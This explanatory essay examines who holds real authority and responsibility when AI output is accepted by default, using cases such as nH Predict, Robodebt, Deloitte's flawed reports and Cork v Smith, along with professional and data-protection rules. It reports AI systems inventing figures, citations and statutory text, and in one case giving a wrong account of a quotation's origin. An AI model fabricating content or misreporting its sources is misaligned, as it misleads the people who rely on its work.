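If a reviewer approves the flood appraisal without opening it, the appraisal still goes to the council without the wall's maintenance cost. The reviewer's name is on the approval and the councillors vote for the wall, but none of them decided to leave the cost out. Working out who should answer for the omission requires separating formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (control over what is decided).

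### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) used this distinction to explain who controls decisions inside an organisation. For example, a board may have the right to reject any project but often approves whatever the executives propose. Someone with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but if they know much less, they will usually accept the proposal because they might pick something worse.

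In their model, a principal has formal authority and a subordinate makes proposals. The principal finds out what the options are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her own favourite. An uninformed one accepts the subordinate's proposal, if there is one. So:

chance that the principal controls the decision = *E*

chance that the subordinate controls it = (1 − *E*) × *e*

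Becoming informed takes effort, and the principal decides how much to make. Suppose the subordinate's favourite option is worth 90% as much to her as her own favourite, and the effort needed to be informed with probability *E* reduces her payoff by *E*²/2 times the value of her own favourite. Her best choice is then *E* = 1 − 0.9*e*, where *e* is the probability that the subordinate is informed.

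| Chance the subordinate is informed | Principal controls the decision | Subordinate controls it | Neither is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 90% | 19% | 73% | 8% |
| 100% | 10% | 90% | 0% |

As the subordinate improves, the principal investigates less and loses control of most decisions, although her rights have not changed. She investigates less because doing more would take more effort than it would be worth to her, not because she is careless.

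In the model, an uninformed subordinate admits it and recommends doing nothing, but AI systems often break this assumption. The AI system in the flood example had no source for the £2.0m of damage and supplied the figure anyway. A principal who treats every answer as informed will overestimate *e* and check too little.

Aghion and Tirole also show that overload and urgent deadlines give subordinates more real authority. They observe that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. Councillors who first see the flood options a week before the vote are in a similar position.

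### How control moves while the signature stays

In the flood appraisal, default acceptance could move control in these steps:

1. A vendor trains the AI model, which affects the options and figures it proposes when nobody specifies them.
2. The council's office configures the system with a template that ranks options by net present value.
3. The professional writes a prompt that does not mention maintenance.
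4. The system produces an appraisal with a blank cell for the wall's upkeep. Anyone who reads it can still correct it.
5. Under the office's procedure, the appraisal goes to the council unless the reviewer objects within five days. The reviewer does nothing, so the earlier choices stand.
6. The council votes for the wall, and its chair signs the decision.

The fifth step, when the reviewer lets the deadline pass, matters most. Until then, the vendor, the office and the professional have only influenced a draft. Afterwards, their choices determine the advice, even though the reviewer and the council keep the same formal powers.

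Park calls a similar structure "stacked delegation", because the organisation delegates judgement to a system whose limits a vendor has set. The organisation controls its prompts and workflows, and its users can judge the answers, but neither can change how the vendor trained the system.

One way to find out who had real authority over a result is to ask who could have changed it by choosing differently. The professional had some control over the blank cell, because a prompt that asked for the upkeep of both options might have filled it. Whoever wrote the template controlled the ranking method. The answer can differ for each assumption, and the "who chose it" column in the assumptions log records much of this information.

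This test can also identify people who did not know they were deciding anything. The vendor's engineers may have influenced the damage figure without having heard of the town. The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, knows what he is proposing and wants it.

### Keeping authority from a better system

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, explain why a principal might refuse to let an AI system decide even when it chooses better than a person. They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model so that the principal gives the final decision either to a human or to an AI system. When the AI system has the final say, the human's work matters only if the system finds no answer, so the human does less of it. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel".

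This example applies their formulas to invented numbers. The principal gets 90% as much value from the human's favourite option as from the principal's own favourite, and the human gets half as much value from the principal's favourite as from the human's own. The human's cost of effort has the same form as before. The table shows how often the human finds an answer and how much value the principal gets, out of a maximum of 100.

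| How often the AI system finds the best option | Human finds an answer, if the human decides | Human finds an answer, if the AI system decides | Value if the human decides | Value if the AI system decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 40% | 81 | 74 |
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 86 | 84 |
| 95% | 53% | 5% | 92 | 95 |

In the middle row, the AI system finds an answer more often than the human does, but the principal still does better by letting the human decide. With no AI system, the human would always look and the principal would get 90. On these numbers, a system that is right 80% of the time makes the principal worse off whoever decides, while one that is right 95% of the time should have the final say.

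When AI output is accepted by default, the system can end up making decisions that the organisation thinks it has left to a human. The organisation's rules say that the human decides, but a human who expects the system's answer to go through has little reason to work on the problem.

The model also implies that a principal might deliberately choose a less reliable AI system so that the human keeps making an effort. That would be hard to defend to anyone harmed by the extra errors. Withholding the final decision from a good system is a milder version of the same idea. Athey and colleagues offer no data, so the model shows only that a better system can be the wrong one to put in charge. The size of the effect depends on how strongly people's effort responds.

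### nH Predict: an estimate and a signature

The outcome of a US lawsuit depends on the difference between formal and real authority. The software at issue, nH Predict, estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. The company behind it, naviHealth, manages this care for Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide public health insurance, mainly to older people. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, has owned naviHealth since 2020.

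The health news outlet STAT began reporting on such estimates in March 2023. Its first article, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, is about Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. Because UnitedHealth was not her insurer, her case is not evidence of how UnitedHealth treats its members.

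STAT later reported that naviHealth required case managers to keep stays within 3% of the number of days the algorithm projected, and later within 1% (Association of Health Care Journalists, *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism*, 2024). When employees argued that patients needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. Futurism, also citing STAT, dates the 3% target to 2022 and the 1% target to 2023, and adds that managers who missed it were disciplined or fired.

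For a 16.6-day estimate, 3% is about twelve hours and 1% is about four. If the target applied to each patient, a case manager had almost no room for judgement. If it applied to the average of a manager's cases, one patient could stay an extra week, but others would have to leave earlier to make up for it. Either way, a manager who disagreed with the estimate would put their own record at risk.

The estimate is based on how long earlier patients stayed. Matching it would be reasonable if it measured how much care a patient needs, but it doesn't. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that length of stay "is not some biological variable", since people also leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues more generally that authority often begins before the final decision,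 when a system turns something like need into a number that an institution can act on.

UnitedHealth disputes that the software decides anything. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says nH Predict helps staff and families plan for a patient's discharge. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage, but only the roughly 122 medical directors, who are physicians, can deny coverage. According to the company, the medical directors review each case individually under Medicare's criteria and do not rely on nH Predict.

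According to the same filing, coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to next review whether a stay is still necessary. At that review, they either extend the stay or refer the case to a physician, who may end coverage. So even by the company's account, the estimate can affect when a patient's coverage comes into question. This is a much smaller effect than the plaintiffs allege, because coordinators have the final say on the date, and the date of a review does not determine its result.

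### What the court has and has not decided

Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealthcare in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining contract claims concern whether the company kept the promise in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about members' care.

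In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over more evidence (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*), including documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations, and how its AI Review Board oversaw the software. The company did not have to disclose the source code. The court left open whether nH Predict is used to make coverage decisions.

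| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict replaced physicians in denying coverage | The plaintiffs | UnitedHealth calls it false; no ruling |
| Managers had to match the estimate to within 3%, then 1% | STAT, citing internal documents | Reported; no ruling |
| Only physicians deny coverage, without relying on nH Predict | UnitedHealth | Supported by company declarations; no ruling |
| The denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled once UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019 | A US Senate investigation, cited by the court | Used to decide which documents were relevant; no ruling on the cause |
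| naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals | UnitedHealth | Accepted by the court when it limited the evidence to be produced |

The rise in denials fits the plaintiffs' account but does not prove it. naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time as its software, so any of them could have caused the rise, and some of the extra denials may have been correct. The Hospitalist reports that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal denials. This could mean most accept the decision, or that people recovering in a nursing home are too ill or too confused by the process to object.

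In August, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) noted that no witnesses to the facts had yet given depositions and that the parties had not argued whether the case could proceed as a class action. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

The documents the court ordered are the ones needed to identify who had real authority. A physician's signature shows who had the right to deny coverage, but information about training, pay, discipline and workload is needed to judge whether that physician could realistically have reached a different answer.

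### Robodebt: a rule that nobody had to learn

Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar harm with a much simpler system, which used no machine learning and applied a fixed rule to welfare recipients' tax records. The government ran it on a large scale from 2016 to 2019. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), from the inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examines the scheme.

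Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office often held only a total for the year, which the scheme spread evenly. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost their job, and received benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. The scheme would assign them A$1,000 of income in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including A$13,000 while they were on benefits. They had truthfully reported no income for that period, but part of their benefit would become a debt.

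Officials had long compared tax and benefit records, but before Robodebt they treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the mismatch, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they did not reply, the department could treat their silence as acceptance and base the debt on the average, a rough calculation.

The Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the planned use of averaging was inconsistent with the law. It also made findings against named people, including that Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the proposal went to Cabinet in 2015, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects that finding.

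The evidence about Robodebt is much stronger than the evidence about nH Predict, because a public inquiry heard witnesses and made findings about Robodebt, whereas no court has decided what nH Predict did. Robodebt also shows that control can move away from the people who issue decisions even when the technology is not advanced. The officials who designed the rule had real authority over hundreds of thousands of debts, while frontline staff had little.

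### Feeling responsible

People who review a machine's output may also feel less responsible for it. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. The screen always showed six possible actions, but a simulated AI system let each participant choose from all six, four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action. In the last situation, every choice led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

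Participants left with one action felt less responsible than the others. They also felt they had less causal influence on the crash and knew less about the situation. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. Decisions were more accurate only in the one-action group, so removing some of the bad options did not measurably improve accuracy until participants had no real choice left.

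Reviewers who can only approve or reject an appraisal are in the same position as participants in the experiment's one-action condition, who could accept the action or refuse it, though an office may think it is giving its reviewers two options. Participants in all the groups rejected every action offered in fewer than 2% of decisions.

The participants were not professional overseers, and nobody could be hurt. The experiment also measured how responsible people felt, which is a poor guide to how much authority they really have. If an AI system offers a council only a flood wall and a catchment scheme, the councillors may feel fully responsible for choosing between them, even though the system left out a lower wall that would have been better than both. Faas and colleagues similarly warn designers against offering "pseudo-choices".

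A person who gives a task to an AI system may also act less honestly than one who does it alone. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had an AI system report for them and set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% were honest. More people were honest when they had to write explicit rules for the system, perhaps because a rule to report a six whatever the die shows is obviously dishonest.

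These experiments involved small payments and deliberate delegation, so they do not measure what happens when someone passively accepts an appraisal. They are more relevant to the person who writes the prompt. A professional who would never invent a damage figure might still ask an AI for "the strongest case for the wall" and use the figure it gives.

### Who should answer

Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper. He argued that people can be responsible only for what they can sufficiently know about and control. A machine that learns can change how it behaves after it leaves the factory, so its maker and operator may be unable to predict what it will do. If so, he concluded, neither can fairly be blamed, and society must either accept that nobody is responsible or stop using such machines.

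Robodebt shows that people can escape blame for years even when no learning system is involved. Its central calculation was a division by 26, and anyone in the department could have tested it on one irregular worker. The nH Predict case does not clearly fit the argument either. If STAT's reporting is accurate, people chose to set targets for staff and penalise them for departing from the estimates. Managers might be unable to predict the estimate for a particular patient, but they could predict that the penalties would make staff follow the estimates.

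Matthias's argument is strongest for an error that nobody could reasonably have found. The £2.0m figure in the flood appraisal comes close to being such an error, because nobody may ever learn why the AI system produced it. But the professional could see that the figure had no source and controlled whether to use it.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares a human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame even if they had little control, and the system's reputation survives. Her examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

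The physicians in the nH Predict case could end up in this position. If the court found that they had merely followed the estimate, the company could say they had broken its rules. Whether that would be fair depends on how many cases each physician had to review and what happened to those who disagreed. A physician who had time to read the file and could extend a stay without penalty would deserve some of the blame, unlike a pilot with only minutes to understand a failing aircraft.

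In Robodebt, welfare recipients were the first to suffer for the system's errors, because they received debt notices and had to prove them wrong. Frontline staff dealt with their anger. The Royal Commission later directed its most serious criticism at ministers and senior officials. An inquiry with the power to demand documents can therefore move blame back towards those who had control, but most failures never get one.

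Another view is that the organisation that deploys a system should always answer for it. The organisation chose the system, could have tested it and benefits from its use. It is also usually better able than an employee to compensate people. Under this rule, an injured person does not have to find out which engineer, manager or reviewer caused the error. The remaining nH Predict claims work this way, since they depend on whether the insurer kept its promise, regardless of who was responsible for breaking it. After Robodebt, the Australian government repaid hundreds of millions of dollars and paid compensation through a class action.

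But an organisation can pay without anyone inside it having to explain what they did. Taxpayers funded the Robodebt repayments, and a separate inquiry had to establish who had known about the legal advice. The organisation may also know less than its vendor about why a model behaves as it does.

The deploying organisation should still answer first, because both other views leave an injured person with nobody suitable to turn to. Its legal liability to that person is a separate question. Within the organisation, people should then answer for what they controlled. If the wall's maintenance turns out to cost £300,000 a year, the council should answer to the town for choosing the wall. The professional should answer for leaving upkeep out of the prompt, the reviewer for not opening the file, and whoever set the five-day rule for letting the appraisal through unchecked.

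## What law and professional rules require of the person who signs

A professional who signs the flood appraisal vouches for a £2.0m damage figure that an AI system supplied without a source. If the figure is wrong, the council might ask for a refund of the fee it paid, complain to the professional's regulator or sue for its losses. Different rules govern each of these. The best-documented cases so far concern fees and discipline, and courts have said much less about damages.

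### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025.

Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, read in a government-funded Deloitte report that a colleague had written a book he had never heard of. The book did not exist (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The report referred to it ten times, according to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte's government-funded report written with AI*. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judge, with her surname misspelt. Deloitte cited a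 real scholar's article about the conditions attached to welfare under the wrong title, and used it to justify a principle of software design.

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. Its staff had used AI at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and complete the citations. They had been trained to check AI output against its sources, and they reviewed the output but missed some of the errors.

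The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had agreed to Deloitte's use of AI, but only for analysing computer code. In a letter of September 2025, the department complained that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references without revealing that AI had probably caused them. It asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back, partly because Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte repaid the money, which was about 22% of the original contract value. In an October apology to the head of the department, Deloitte's Australian chief executive accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). This went further than Deloitte's September explanation that the review had taken place but missed some errors.

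Deloitte maintained throughout that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. That is plausible if AI only tidied the citations after the analysis was complete. But the assurance came from Deloitte's own review, under its chief risk officer, and replacing a false reference doesn't show that the argument it supported is sound. The review also didn't find everything that needed correcting. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2026) carries a notice of further corrections in February 2026, four months after the department published the first corrected version.

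### The same problem again

Deloitte had similar trouble in Canada. According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), the firm's report for a provincial government on shortages of nurses and doctors cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Deloitte had helped write the government's response to the journalists who exposed the errors.

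In October 2026, errors came to light in the kind of document this professional might sign, a Deloitte cost-benefit analysis of merging three universities. Western Australia had paid A$166,000 for it. Online critics found references to sources that did not exist, and Deloitte called the errors minor. Guardian Australia then found wrong sums in the appendix. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the example of two costs that add up to A$659m but were listed as totalling A$399m.

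The government has asked for a refund. Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors* adds that the state has suspended Deloitte from most of its contracts for three months. The article appears to be a rewrite of a broadcaster's story, and no better source for the suspension has been found.

Deloitte again assured its client that the errors don't change the modelling or the findings. Whether this is true depends on which numbers the model used. If it used the two costs separately, the wrong total is only a misprint, but if it used the total, one option looks A$260m cheaper than it should. Deloitte could settle the question by publishing the calculation with the correct figure. Times Higher Education's *Proponents and detractors dig in over Western Australia merger* reports that the state has not decided on the merger and that a new business case will examine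 the costs and benefits further.

Unlike the first Australian report, this one disclosed that Deloitte had used AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. The disclosure gave readers a reason to be careful, but the errors still reached the client.

Other firms have had similar failures. The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations* describes one at the accountants EY and an apology by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell to a New York court. The consequences for consultants have been mostly commercial because management consultants, unlike solicitors, do not generally need a licence that a regulator could take away.

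### Cork v Smith: three lawyers and one unread rule

The English judgment in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, May 2026) is the clearest record of how unverified AI material gets past a chain of reviewers.

The case began as a routine, uncontested application to transfer insolvency cases from one practitioner to another. The draft order would also have released the outgoing practitioner from liability, and the judge asked which law allowed the court to do that for a liquidator. The law firm Pinsent Masons replied by quoting rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules. The judge looked it up and found that the real rule 12.37(5) was about something else; the quoted words appeared nowhere in the rules.

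A junior solicitor, whom the judgment calls Lawyer A, got them from the firm's AI system. The firm gave the court 59 pages of Lawyer A's conversation with the system. When Lawyer A asked for the exact text, the system invented it, then warned that the wording might be inaccurate and recommended checking it on the government's legislation website. It repeated the warning on the day the letter went out. At 2.42pm it advised quoting the verified text or presenting the words as a paraphrase. Lawyer A removed the quotation marks, left the rest of the passage looking like a quotation and sent the letter at 2.51pm.

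Two more senior lawyers had approved the letter by then. The partner replied at 1.10pm that it looked "good to go", without checking the rule. The senior associate had previously searched for such a power and found none, but assumed that Lawyer A had done better. She gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already seen it. Neither knew that AI had produced the text. Apparently none of the three lawyers opened the rule, which would have taken a few minutes.

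The second letter made matters worse. The judge asked where the words had come from, and the firm answered that they summarised several provisions and had never been meant as a quotation. On the evidence, nobody had summarised anything. The senior associate had suggested explaining that the text was a conclusion drawn from "X Y and Z", and Lawyer A pasted her message into the AI system, which supplied provisions to replace the letters. The firm's explanation was unfaithful because it gave a plausible rationale, written afterwards, in place of the true one, which was that a machine had made the text up. The system also gave a wrong account at one point, when it told Lawyer A that the quotation had come from Lawyer A's messages.

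Judge Mullen found that the two senior lawyers had not meant to mislead the court but should have checked the text and had failed to supervise Lawyer A adequately. He publicly criticised both lawyers and the firm. Pinsent Masons had already reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, and had agreed to cover its former clients' extra costs. The judge considered contempt proceedings against Lawyer A but decided they would be disproportionate. He made no final findings of fact, and Lawyer A had not given evidence, so the SRA could reach a different view of who knew what.

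He also wrote that he might have taken no action beyond costs if the firm had given the true reason and apologised when he first asked.

### What courts expect of lawyers

Judge Mullen relied on a 2025 ruling known as *Ayinde*, in which a senior judge, Dame Victoria Sharp, said that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI, just as they are responsible for the work of a trainee. Under the SRA's rules, solicitors must not mislead the court, and they remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf.

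So a supervisor who doesn't know that a draft came from AI still has to answer for it. Not knowing helped the two senior lawyers against any suggestion of dishonesty, but it did not excuse their failure to check. The firm's written policy, which already warned of invented output and required someone qualified to check it, did not protect them either.

Mason's *Training officers of the court in the age of AI* says that hardly a week passes without such a judgment. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* reports another 2026 case, *Munir*, in which an immigration tribunal warned that lawyers who fail to supervise the use of AI are likely to be referred to the SRA. The law firm CMS describes a ruling, *Godwin v Godwin*, under which a court may treat a witness statement cautiously if AI helped to produce it and the court cannot be satisfied that the words are the witness's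 own. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on court procedure in England and Wales, is consulting on new rules about AI in court documents.

### Negligence: following the machine and overruling it

None of these rulings decided a negligence claim. Gatehouse Chambers' *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026) predicts that such claims will follow. To succeed, a client generally has to show that the professional owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused a loss of a kind the duty covered.

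English law has no separate standard for professional advice prepared with AI. Under two older cases, *Bolam* and *Bolitho*, a court asks whether a responsible body of the same profession would have acted the same way, and whether their practice is logically defensible. If most appraisers accepted AI figures unchecked, that would not necessarily protect them, because a judge could find the practice illogical.

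Suppose the wall costs £300,000 a year to maintain and the council sues for its £2.9m loss. The council would argue that any competent appraiser checks for maintenance costs. The professional cannot answer that the AI system left the cell blank, since noticing the blank was part of the job. A better defence might be that the council would have built the wall anyway, so the omission caused no loss. The best defence would be that the professional had warned the council in writing that the figure was missing, because the council would then have taken that risk knowingly.

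Overruling the system can also be negligent. Suppose it had entered £300,000 and the professional had deleted the figure because it looked too high. If an engineer had supported the change with good reasons, a later overspend would not prove negligence, since competent people are sometimes wrong. Without a recorded reason, the deleted figure would be the council's best evidence that the professional had ignored a warning.

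### What mock jurors make of it

Experiments on how people judge these situations come mostly from medicine in the United States, where juries decide many malpractice cases.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults each read one of four stories about a doctor choosing a treatment. In the stories, an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, the doctor followed or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants blamed doctors less for following a recommendation of standard care than for rejecting one, but rejecting a recommendation of non-standard care did not similarly reduce blame.

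*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) asked more than 1,300 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

| What the AI system did | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI system | 56% | 65% |
| It also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
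| It also missed the problem, and jurors learned how often it does | 34% | 56% |
| It found the problem, and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |
| It found the problem, and jurors learned how often it raises false alarms | 49% | 73% |

If the AI system had made the same mistake as the radiologist, that gave the radiologist little protection unless jurors also saw the system's error rate. Disagreeing with a system that turned out to be right counted against the radiologist, though much less so in the brain-bleed case once jurors knew that the system often raised false alarms. An office that measures its AI system's error rate therefore has some protection for reviewers who sensibly overrule the system.

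A later experiment by the same group suggests that the order of work matters. About 75% of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who looked at the scan only once, after AI had flagged it, compared with about 53% when the radiologist looked both before and after seeing the AI result.

The participants read short scenarios and did not deliberate as a jury would. English professional negligence claims go to a judge without a jury, and an appraisal rarely has an outcome as clear as a missed bleed. I expect the direction of the results to carry over better than the percentages. A judge can also see in hindsight that the machine was right.

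### US banking guidance and its exclusion of generative AI

Banks have had formal guidance on models for longer than most professions. In April 2026, three US regulators replaced their main guidance, SR 11-7 of 2011, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30bn in assets.

Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective and the standing to get things changed. The reviewer in the flood example, who could only object within five days, would probably lack that standing. Banks that buy a model from a vendor should still learn how it works, what data went into it and how well it performs, even if the vendor keeps some details secret.

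A footnote in the federal guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. Banks may therefore use these systems, but the exclusion does not mean that regulators found them safe, and the guidance gives no detailed advice on how to validate them.

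SR 26-2 is not enforceable, even for the models it covers, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management.

The boundary will be awkward in practice. If an AI agent writes an ordinary statistical model to forecast loan losses, the model appears to be in scope, but the agent that chose its assumptions is not. Simple spreadsheet arithmetic is also out of scope, so a bank that applied these definitions to the flood appraisal would have to validate a model that estimated flood damage, but not the net present value calculation that left out the maintenance cost.

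### Accountants, auditors, actuaries and surveyors

Since December 2024, the international ethics code for accountants has required an accountant who wants to use the output of technology to decide whether it is appropriate for the purpose. One factor is whether the accountant can understand, use and explain the technology, or can consult an expert who can. Menzies (2026), writing in *AI in practice* after the case of Cork v Smith, reminded members of the Scottish accountancy body ICAS that AI does not reduce their responsibility for accuracy or judgement.

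Auditors have a stricter duty to keep records. ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, requires the file to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and which significant judgements it made. A saved AI answer does not meet this standard if the file doesn't show how the team tested it. In June 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council warned that the largest firms were failing to monitor how AI and automation affected the quality of their audits, as Paoli notes.

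ASOP 56, the US actuarial standard on modelling, accepts that actuaries will sometimes use a model they can't fully inspect. In that case, they should make a reasonable attempt to understand its purpose, general operation, main sensitivities and limitations, and disclose how far they relied on it. An actuary who doesn't know where a number came from can then at least tell the client. The standard was written for conventional models, but it suits AI-generated analysis quite well.

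Surveyors have the most specific rules. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has a mandatory standard on AI, which took effect in March 2026. When AI has a material effect on a service, surveyors must record in writing whether they judge its output to be reliable, and must tell the client in writing beforehand when and why they will use it. If Deloitte's consultants in Australia had worked under such a rule, they could have faced disciplinary action for using AI on the citations without telling the client, provided that use counted as material.

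### When a signature does not make it a human decision

Under data protection law, it matters whether a person really took a decision. The law covers decisions about individuals, so it doesn't apply to the choice between a wall and a catchment scheme. It would apply if the council used an AI system to score households seeking flood-door grants, and an officer signed each refusal.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, with safeguards that normally include the right to contest the decision and to have a human intervene. Under EU regulators' guidelines, a token signature is not enough to avoid the rule. The reviewer must have the authority and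 competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant information.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to scores produced before the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave banks a score for each person's likelihood of repaying. It argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer fully for the decision, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have had to.

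By the same reasoning, the council's grant score could count as the decision, whoever signs the letter. The reasoning would also raise hard questions about a tool like nH Predict if staff followed its estimates as closely as STAT reported. In February 2025, the Court added in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision about them, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

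The UK changed its version of the rules on solely automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. The Act allows most such decisions with safeguards, including a right to human intervention, but keeps tight limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records.

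The Act does not specify how much time or evidence makes an officer's involvement meaningful. Officers have a good case that theirs is if they read the application, can award the grant against the score and sometimes do so, but not if they approve sixty refusals an hour and have never changed one.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both the company that makes a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it. High-risk uses include certain decisions on credit, jobs and public benefits. A flood appraisal is probably not high-risk, but the grant score might be.

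Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse what it produces. Article 26 requires the user to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 86 gives anyone adversely affected by such a decision a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

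These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk requirements, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as machinery that already have EU safety rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same list, so people will probably struggle to rely on it before December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, but the European Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025, so anyone relying on it should check the current text.

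### Where the rules agree and where they conflict

All these rules make a person or an organisation responsible for the output, never the AI system. Most also call for that person to know the output's limits and be free to reject it. A reviewer who lacks the time or authority to disagree would not satisfy SR 26-2, the GDPR or the AI Act, although only the GDPR is currently enforceable on that point.

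The rules differ on disclosure and on how much the professional must understand. A surveyor must tell the client in advance about using AI, whereas the duties in *Ayinde* concern whether the work is accurate, and the Civil Justice Council is still considering what lawyers should have to declare. An actuary may rely on a partly opaque model and disclose that, but a solicitor may not quote a rule without reading it, even with a note that AI supplied it.

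Auditors and surveyors have to write down how they judged the AI's output. Some firms may be tempted to keep fewer records, because a file that shows a reviewer overruling a correct warning will help anyone who sues. But records can also protect reviewers, who cannot prove that they checked anything without them. Although Pinsent Masons' 59 pages of chat were very damaging to Lawyer A, they also supported the senior lawyers' account that they had not known about the AI.

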